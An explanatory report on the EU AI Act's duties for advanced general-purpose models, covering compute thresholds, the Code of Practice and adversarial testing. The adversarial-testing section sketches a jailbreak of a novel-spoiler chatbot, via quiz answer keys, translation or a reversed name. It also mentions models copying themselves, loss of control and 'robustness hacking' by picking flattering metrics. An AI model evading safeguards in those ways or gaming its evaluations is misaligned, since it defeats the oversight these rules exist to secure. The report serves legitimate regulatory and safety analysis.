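# EU AI Act duties to test and secure the most advanced general-purpose AI models

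## Which models and companies do the rules cover?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages. Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as harmful manipulation, and puts heavier duties on systems used in areas like employment or border management. Chapter V instead regulates the underlying models, however they are later used. These are the trained networks on which companies build chatbots, coding assistants and agents. Only the European Commission enforces that chapter, through its AI Office.

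Chapter V of the AI Act has two tiers of duties. Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Companies with the most advanced models must also test them, including with adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Few companies are in this upper tier, and whether a company is in it depends largely on a threshold for the amount of computation used to train its model.

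### General-purpose models and their providers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. Developers would find it hard to tell from this definition whether their own model is covered, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The threshold is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The Commission checked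 it against eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training had taken an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it isn't general. A model below the compute threshold is still covered if it is general. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them is taking a risk.

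The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. This applies wherever the company is based. "Placing on the market" covers downloads, cloud services, chatbots, phone apps and programming interfaces through which other firms' software can use the model. The Commission also counts internal use if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

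A developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If another firm then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that firm becomes the model's provider. An open-source licence can exempt a provider from the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Such a model also remains subject to the additional duties for the upper tier.

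### How a model comes to be classed as posing systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as "systemic" if it is tied specifically to a general-purpose model's "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the Commission expects it to rise as the field advances.

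Under Article 51, a model can fall into the class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. The second is by designation, if the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria for designation, and the Commission gives as examples the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Designation lets the Commission include a model that was trained with less compute but is as capable or as widely used as the leading ones.

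The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will pass it. Developers allocate computing time well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the run starts. A notice may therefore be due before the model exists. It must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at the figure.

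When a provider gives notice that its model is over the threshold, it may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Realistically, it has to show that the model is less capable than the best ones, using actual or forecast benchmark results. Pointing to safeguards won't work, because the Commission's position is that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are there to manage. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the provider is making its case, and they stop only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. The Commission can withdraw its acceptance if the facts change.

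If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and may fine the provider. A provider whose model was designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text of these rules, requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. There is no clear sign that it has published one, so for now outsiders mostly have to estimate compute to work out for themselves which models are covered.

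### Estimating the compute of a large model

For a dense language model of the usual kind, the Commission accepts a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

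Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, which is too small to bring this one below the threshold. A model with about 107 billion parameters and the same training data would be almost exactly at the threshold, so a 30% error could put its estimate on either side.

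Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved.

"Cumulative" compute includes everything that adds to the model's capabilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and the generation of synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, red-teaming, and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. If it distils a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, meaning it uses the parent's outputs to train the smaller one, it can also leave out the compute that went into the parent. This last exclusion looks like the main weakness, because distillation can give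 a model much of a larger model's ability while keeping its own compute low. The presumption wouldn't cover such a model, though the Commission could still designate it.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Thousands of firms fine-tune models that others have developed. The Act doesn't specify when such a firm becomes a provider in its own right, so the Commission set out a test in July 2025. Under this test, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

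For the Llama model above, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. If the firm modifying a model doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A firm that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the upper-tier duties, including notification. For the ordinary documentation duties, it has to cover only what it changed.

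The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications come close to the one-third limit today and calls the criterion forward-looking. It made the limit relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a big model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would have treated the two differently. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. A short fine-tune meant to remove a model's refusals would fall far below a third, yet it could change the risk more than a long, harmless one. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission has some room to depart from it, but it hasn't explained how it would do so.

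Anything the original developer does to a model after starting the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities, is part of that same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. The developer must keep assessing risks throughout.

### Has the threshold moved?

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still sets the training compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The one-third rule for modifiers is also unchanged in an August 2026 copy of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

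France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chaired the Code of Practice, supported a revision. The Commission can revise the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to anything, and Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

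The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wrote its detailed requirements on the assumption that they would apply to 5 to 15 providers. The compute threshold worried them, presumably because it is fixed while training runs keep growing. Each year it covers models further from the frontier, yet the chapter requires work that only large, well-funded developers do routinely. At the end of 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still referred to "a handful of companies".

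A big developer releases several models a year, so tens of models doesn't mean tens of providers. But there is a hint that the group has outgrown the chairs' range. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission was going through replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, to questions about their safety and security measures. Some of those companies may well have no model above the threshold.

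The threshold can also miss models it should cover. As *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out, an efficient model can reach dangerous capabilities with less compute than an inefficient one just above the threshold. The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models, but the same internal note said the Commission had lowered the priority of its work on systemic-risk criteria. Industry objections to the threshold tend to concern models it covers needlessly, and no lobby is pressing for it to cover the models it misses.

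### Adversarial testing in plain words

Adversarial testing is a deliberate attempt to make an AI model fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before somebody else exploits them. Most tests instead measure how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. The most common form of adversarial testing is red-teaming, in which people or other AI models attack the model's safeguards, the measures that keep it from causing harm. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

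Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and doesn't want it to give away the endings. When a reader asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses to say. A tester then jailbreaks it by asking for an answer key to a school quiz on the last chapter, in which one of the answers is the murderer's name. The developer might respond with more refusal training, or with a filter that blocks any output containing the name next to the word "murderer". The tester then asks for the quiz in Portuguese, or for the name spelled backwards.

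The example shows why a test of this kind is hard to finish. A successful attack proves there is a weakness, but a week without one may only mean that the testers ran out of ideas or time. A missed weakness matters little in the detective novel example, but the Act's upper tier covers models whose forbidden answers might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

### What the Code of Practice is

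The Act states its testing and security requirements in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes what a company could do to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) puts their number at 13. They wrote three drafts before the final text, with comments from companies, academics and civil society.

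The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is for providers of models with systemic risk. That last chapter is the one that matters here, and it has ten commitments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through them in simple terms. In short, a signatory promises to:

- write a Framework, a document that sets out how it handles systemic risk across its models, and keep it current
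- identify the systemic risks of each model, analyse them (this is where adversarial testing comes in), and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead
- put safeguards in place, and separately protect the model from theft and tampering
- send the AI Office a Model Report on each model before release
- give named parts of the organisation responsibility for the risks, report serious incidents, and keep records for at least ten years.

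The Act is binding, and the Code is a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate that they comply with it. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have judged the Code adequate for that purpose. Signing alone doesn't prove compliance, and a company must still do what it committed to. The Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Signatories don't get a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, which are formal technical norms that European bodies have yet to complete for these models, will provide one, and the Code is a stopgap until then.

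A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show by "other adequate means" how it meets them. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

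### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations as signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as much smaller companies such as Pleias, LINAGORA and Bria AI. A company may sign the safety chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk and no plans for one, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the list can't be used to count the providers that have such models. Some developers of large models are not on the list, including Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

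xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the safety chapter alone. It gets the benefits of the Code for its testing and security duties and has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. For the duties in this report, then, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta still hadn't signed a year later, on the eve of enforcement, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

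The complaint about overreach has some logic, because the Code is far more specific than the law, and a company that stays out can still argue that doing less satisfies the law. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to follow, since a company outside the Code has no agreed method for complying and has to find out case by case what the AI Office will accept.

### When the duties apply

Three dates matter, and the third causes the most confusion.

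- **2 August 2025.** The duties apply to any general-purpose model that a provider places on the EU market from this day on. Providers that already had a model above the threshold in training or in planning had two weeks to notify the Commission.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission can enforce the duties, with fines among other powers.
- **2 August 2027.** Providers must have brought the models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line.

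In the year between the first two dates, the duties were binding, but the Commission could not enforce them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also promised that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they hadn't implemented every commitment at once. That promise has since expired. The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models began as planned, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed.

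The 2027 deadline also appears to cover updated versions of older models, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. Meta released Llama 3 405B in 2024, for example, and has until August 2027 to make it comply. A model that Meta has trained from scratch and launched in the EU since August 2025 has had to comply from its first day, whether or not Meta signed the Code.

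## What does the Act itself say about adversarial testing and cybersecurity?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act lists, in one paragraph, all four extra duties for providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Under point (a), a provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing. Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. Point (c) requires it to report serious incidents, and point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

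The paragraph contains no numbers and names no tests, and the Act doesn't define adversarial testing. Lawyers therefore look to the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, and to Annex XI, which lists what providers must document. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the EU's Court of Justice has given them a lot of weight. Because the article is so short, a few words in a recital can determine what a company has to do.

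### The duty to evaluate and attack the model

The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two demands are in tension because a protocol becomes standard once enough people have tried it and agreed on it, and by then there are often new attacks that it doesn't cover. Nolte and colleagues worry that formal technical standards can similarly fall behind the technology.

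"Standardised" probably means only that the provider needs a written procedure that it applies in the same way each time and that others could repeat. If the word meant a formal European standard, nobody could have complied when the duty began to apply in August 2025, because no such standard existed.

"State of the art" is harder to define. For high-risk AI systems, Article 8 of the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, but Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". The omission could mean that developers of the most advanced models must use the best methods known, even if only a few laboratories use them, or it may be an accident of drafting. Nine months after the Code of Practice came out, a group of 17 researchers was still working on how to establish what the phrase requires (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose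 AI Risk Management*).

The provider must both conduct adversarial testing and document it, so testing without a usable record doesn't comply. Recital 114, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, adds that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and keep assessing its risks throughout its lifecycle. The recital leaves open whether the testers are the provider's own staff or independent outsiders.

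Annex XI is just as flexible. Its second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires providers to describe in detail their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", as quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*. Providers must also describe how they adapted the model, for instance through fine-tuning or alignment (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend).

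This requirement applies only "where applicable", but Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for every model in the class, so providers should always have something to describe. The "and/or" means that a provider can satisfy the text by testing only in-house, though the Code gives outside testers a larger role. The public won't learn much from the paperwork, because confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain under Article 55.

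Providers must also do this testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", which narrows the duty. Article 55 is concerned with a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but not with one that only gets it to reveal a novel's ending.

Between those extremes the scope is less clear. Recital 110 lists many examples of systemic risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. It also lists harmful bias, disinformation and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The binding definition in Article 3(65) is narrower because it covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models.

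Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to this restriction in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue for a broader concept of systemic risk because discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) can arise in all sorts of models and still do damage on a large scale. But a provider's lawyer could use the same observation to argue that the company needn't test for discrimination at all, since less advanced models discriminate too. Carey (2025) argues more generally in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes the uncertainty about systemic risk part of the law instead of resolving it.

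The Code removes some of this doubt for signatories. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Code names four risks every signatory has to assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A provider that has not signed the Code has to defend its own choice of which risks to assess.

### The duty to protect the model and its infrastructure

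Point (d) covers the model and its "physical infrastructure", which would include the servers that hold it. Recital 115 lists the dangers a provider should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model. It suggests securing the model's weights (its parameters), algorithms, servers and data sets with digital and physical access controls.

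According to the recital, this protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate". The qualifier makes sense for open-weight models, because nobody needs to steal parameters that anyone can download. The provider still has a reason to protect them before release, while it decides whether publishing them is safe.

The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most advanced general-purpose models but an "appropriate" level for high-risk AI systems, and Nolte and colleagues consider whether the difference in wording matters. In ordinary English, something adequate is good enough, while something appropriate is right for the situation, which may call for more. One possible reason for the difference is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider can't foresee every attack, whereas a high-risk system usually works in a narrower setting where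 its provider can assess the dangers more precisely.

On the other hand, recital 115 uses both words in a single sentence about the same measures. Several other language versions of the Act also use one word in both places, such as "angemessen" in German and "approprié" in French. Nolte and colleagues leave the question open and want technical standards to settle it. The second reading looks stronger because all language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so a distinction that exists in English but not in German or French is a weak basis for a lower level of security.

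### Does the Act require robust models or only tested ones?

The Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, which two research institutes launched in April 2026, is the first scholarly work devoted entirely to this part of the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Article 55 has at least three such ambiguities that matter for adversarial testing. The biggest is whether a provider fulfils its duty by testing its model thoroughly, even if attacks on the model easily succeed.

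Point (a) can be read as requiring providers only to test their models, because its verbs are "perform", "conducting" and "documenting". A provider can do all of these and still end up with a fragile model. Article 15 supports this reading because it explicitly requires a result, namely that high-risk systems "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The lawmakers could have used similar wording in point (a).

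Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act contains no explicit robustness requirement for general-purpose models. In machine learning, robustness means a model's ability to withstand both accidents, such as noisy data or inputs unlike those it was trained on, and deliberate attempts to make it fail. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as using "robustness" only for accidents and covering deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". So in their view, a provider has no explicit duty to make its model cope with unfamiliar data, but it does have a duty to protect the model against attackers.

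That duty is the main argument on the other side. Point (d) requires an adequate *level* of protection, which is a result. Point (b) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, and mitigation is one of the purposes of the testing in point (a). If a provider's red team found a reliable way to get instructions for a nerve agent out of the model, and the provider carefully recorded the finding but released the model unchanged, with no other measure to stop misuse, it would be hard to say that the provider had mitigated the risk.

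The Act seems to require a result, but it sets no pass mark. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous biological advice and 20 succeed, nothing in Article 55 specifies whether that 2% success rate is acceptable. That presumably depends on how useful the 20 answers would be to an attacker and whether the provider would notice someone making hundreds of attempts.

Providers can't be expected to prevent every successful attack. Discussing high-risk systems, Nolte and colleagues explain that developers can't anticipate every type of attack, and can't guarantee complete protection even against known types because attackers adapt to each defence. The rules for those systems therefore accept some remaining risk. Article 55 doesn't expressly do so, but recital 115 calls for protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which suggests that some risk is acceptable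 here too. A successful jailbreak after release doesn't in itself prove that the provider broke the law.

The Act also doesn't prescribe how to measure resistance to attack. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data altered to mislead it. The smaller the drop, the more robust the model. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another. They want further research on "robustness hacking", by which they seem to mean choosing the measure that makes the model look most robust. A provider that picks its own attacks, measure and threshold could easily do this.

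### Where do jailbreaks belong?

Jailbreaks can fall under three of the four points. Testers use them in the adversarial testing required by point (a). A jailbreak that works makes misuse easier, so stopping it is risk mitigation under point (b). Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things to consider in cybersecurity protection, so jailbreaks can also fall under point (d).

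Nolte and colleagues argue that jailbreaks fall under cybersecurity, and they rely on more than the recital. The Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems cover attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses, and a jailbreak fits that description well. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also defines cybersecurity broadly, as protecting computer systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyberthreats". Those other persons could include the victims of an attack planned with a jailbroken model.

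There are also reasons to doubt this reading. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually hasn't broken into anything. They may be a paying customer using the normal chat interface, and most of the measures in recital 115, such as securing servers and controlling physical access, wouldn't stop them. "Circumvention of safety measures" could instead refer to an intruder who switches off a filter, or to someone who fine-tunes a stolen model so that it stops refusing requests. The recital only states that providers should "duly consider" circumvention, and it can't add a duty that the article doesn't contain.

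The provider has to deal with dangerous jailbreaks in any case, but the standard might depend on whether they count as a matter of cybersecurity or purely of mitigation. Cybersecurity protection has to reach an adequate level, while mitigation leaves the provider more freedom to choose where it reduces the risk. For example, it could tolerate a model that is fairly easy to jailbreak if it monitors accounts closely and suspends the ones that ask about pathogens. The classification may also affect which team does the work, since the people who guard a company's servers are rarely the people who train its models to refuse.

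The duties are probably best read as overlapping. Recital 110 lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, so a provider can't assess that risk properly without knowing how well its safeguards withstand attack. The Code treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of its safety mitigations, separate from the security mitigations that protect the model against theft. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

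### How far does a duty on the model reach?

Many safeguards against jailbreaks are outside the model. A commercial chatbot may use one filter to check the question before the model receives it, another to check the answer, and monitoring software to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. In the Act's terms, the model is one component of an AI system, and Nolte and colleagues count input and output processing among the other components. Article 55 requires adversarial testing "of the model" and protection "for the general-purpose AI model".

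Read strictly, this means the provider should test the model without its filters and can't count them in its favour. This approach has some merit, because a chatbot's filters are separate from the model. A thief who copies the parameters doesn't get the filters, which stay on the provider's servers, and a business customer that builds its own product on the model may use different filters or none. Testing the complete chatbot could therefore give a false picture of what the model would do elsewhere.

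But the strict reading fits badly with the rest of the text. Point (b) includes risks from the *use* of a model, and people use models through systems. According to recital 114, the duties are the same whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a system or product. Recital 110 lists access to tools and the way a provider releases a model among the risk factors, and neither is a property of the parameters.

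Offering a chatbot also counts as placing its model on the market, so OpenAI can't argue that it released only a chatbot and not the model inside it. The European Commission added in 2024 that the exception for some purely internal uses doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The sensible conclusion is that a provider may rely on filters and monitoring it controls, but must test whether they work and can't assume that others will add them. If people can reach a model only through the provider's own chatbot, most of the protection could be outside the model. If business customers reach it through a programming interface, the provider controls some of the filters and the customers control the rest. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can run it without filters, so only the safeguards in the model itself count, and people can try to remove those through further training.

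No duty on the model's provider can cover everything that happens downstream. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier criticism that the Act defines systemic risk at the level of the model, while many harms arise in systems and applications. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model's developer can't foresee all the risks that appear once another firm connects it to particular tools. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better inside the model, because otherwise every firm that builds on it would have to add its own.

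The same model can also fall under two sets of rules. If a firm builds a model with systemic risk into a recruitment tool, the model's developer still has its duties under Article 55, and the tool must meet Article 15, which requires it to withstand accidental errors. Article 55 has no such requirement. But the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, apply only from December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a provider can meet all the Act's duties for general-purpose models without showing that its model copes with messy data.

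### How the duties entered the Act

The Act's drafting history helps explain some of the gaps. Nobody planned a new regulation when the European Commission adopted an AI strategy in 2018 and set up a group of experts to draft ethics guidelines, according to a published introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Nolte and colleagues traced the terms and found that the 2019 guidelines treated resistance to attacks as part of "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, moved resistance to attacks under cybersecurity and left robustness to cover accidents. This history is one reason Nolte and colleagues class jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter.

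That first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for what were then called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and negotiators reached a compromise that December. It became Chapter V of the Act, which has two tiers of duties.

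Lawmakers had years to work on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together in Article 15, but they added Article 55 late, during a political dispute. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this may be why Article 55 has no robustness requirement, though the Act doesn't give a reason. If that is right, the omission is weak evidence of what lawmakers wanted, and a court should hesitate before concluding that they deliberately allowed models that aren't robust.

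### The missing harmonised standard

Under the Act, technical standards can make vague duties precise. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, and if it accepts the result, the standard becomes "harmonised". A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it has complied with the duties the standard covers. A good standard for Article 55 could specify which attacks to try, how to measure the results and perhaps what level of protection is adequate.

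No harmonised standard appears to cover Article 55 yet. In 2023 the Commission sent standardisation request M/593 to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. Nolte and colleagues report that the request includes robustness and cybersecurity, but for AI systems rather than models. The resulting standards should therefore help mainly with Article 15. A provider of a general-purpose model could borrow methods from them, but wouldn't get the presumption of conformity for its own duties. High-risk systems can also use a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act as proof that they meet the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers, an option Article 55 doesn't offer.

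Until there is a harmonised standard for Article 55, providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does, though the text of the Act doesn't support this.

Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this means that once the first standard for Article 55 is published, even companies that had built their testing around the Code could no longer rely on it. They would have to adopt the standard or show that their existing methods are an adequate alternative. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, so if the first one covered only cybersecurity, it would be unclear whether signatories could still rely on the Code for adversarial testing.

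## What adversarial testing does the Code of Practice ask for?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) expands the few lines of Article 55 into a procedure for signatories. A signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one, largely by testing, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards or security mitigations and repeats the steps. It must complete this process before placing the model on the EU market, and it reports the results to the AI Office.

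The loop contains two kinds of test that are easy to confuse because people call both red-teaming. A capability test measures how much the model could help someone do harm without safeguards. A safeguard test measures how well the refusals, filters and monitoring hold up when someone tries to get round them. For the chatbot that mustn't give away the ending of a detective novel, a capability test checks whether the model knows who the murderer is, and a safeguard test checks whether a reader can get it to reveal the name.

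### Identifying the risks

Appendix 1.4 defines the four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess under Commitment 2:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where the model makes an attack or accident much easier to bring about or much more harmful
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, where the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically
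- harmful manipulation, where the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For CBRN and cyber risks, the Code's criterion is whether the model "significantly" lowers the barriers for attackers or raises the damage they can do. This implies comparing what attackers could do with the model to what they could do without it, so a model that only repeats a school textbook adds little.

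The signatory must also compile its own list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, and harm to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The signatory then keeps the risks that meet the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk. It should also consider whether a risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, moves faster than anyone can respond, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do great harm. The signatory can conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, but it must describe to the AI Office how it chose its risks.

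In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs urged the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Commission may want a broader scope. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that when enforcement began, the Commission named the four specified risks and added threats to fundamental rights. That doesn't create a fifth specified risk, but a signatory that had dismissed threats to fundamental rights in a single sentence would be wise to reassess them.

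For each risk it has identified, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. The Code lets the signatory decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. The later tests only have to match the attackers in these scenarios, so a signatory that imagines unskilled attackers gets an easier test. Scenarios are presumably harder to write for manipulation than for weapons, since persuasion is an ordinary part of life and the harm is harder to define. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories and the AI Office discussed how to identify scenarios for manipulation.

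### Finding out what the model can do

Under Commitment 3, the signatory first gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for instance from scientific literature, incident databases, expert interviews and the capabilities of competing models. It then uses this information to design the tests.

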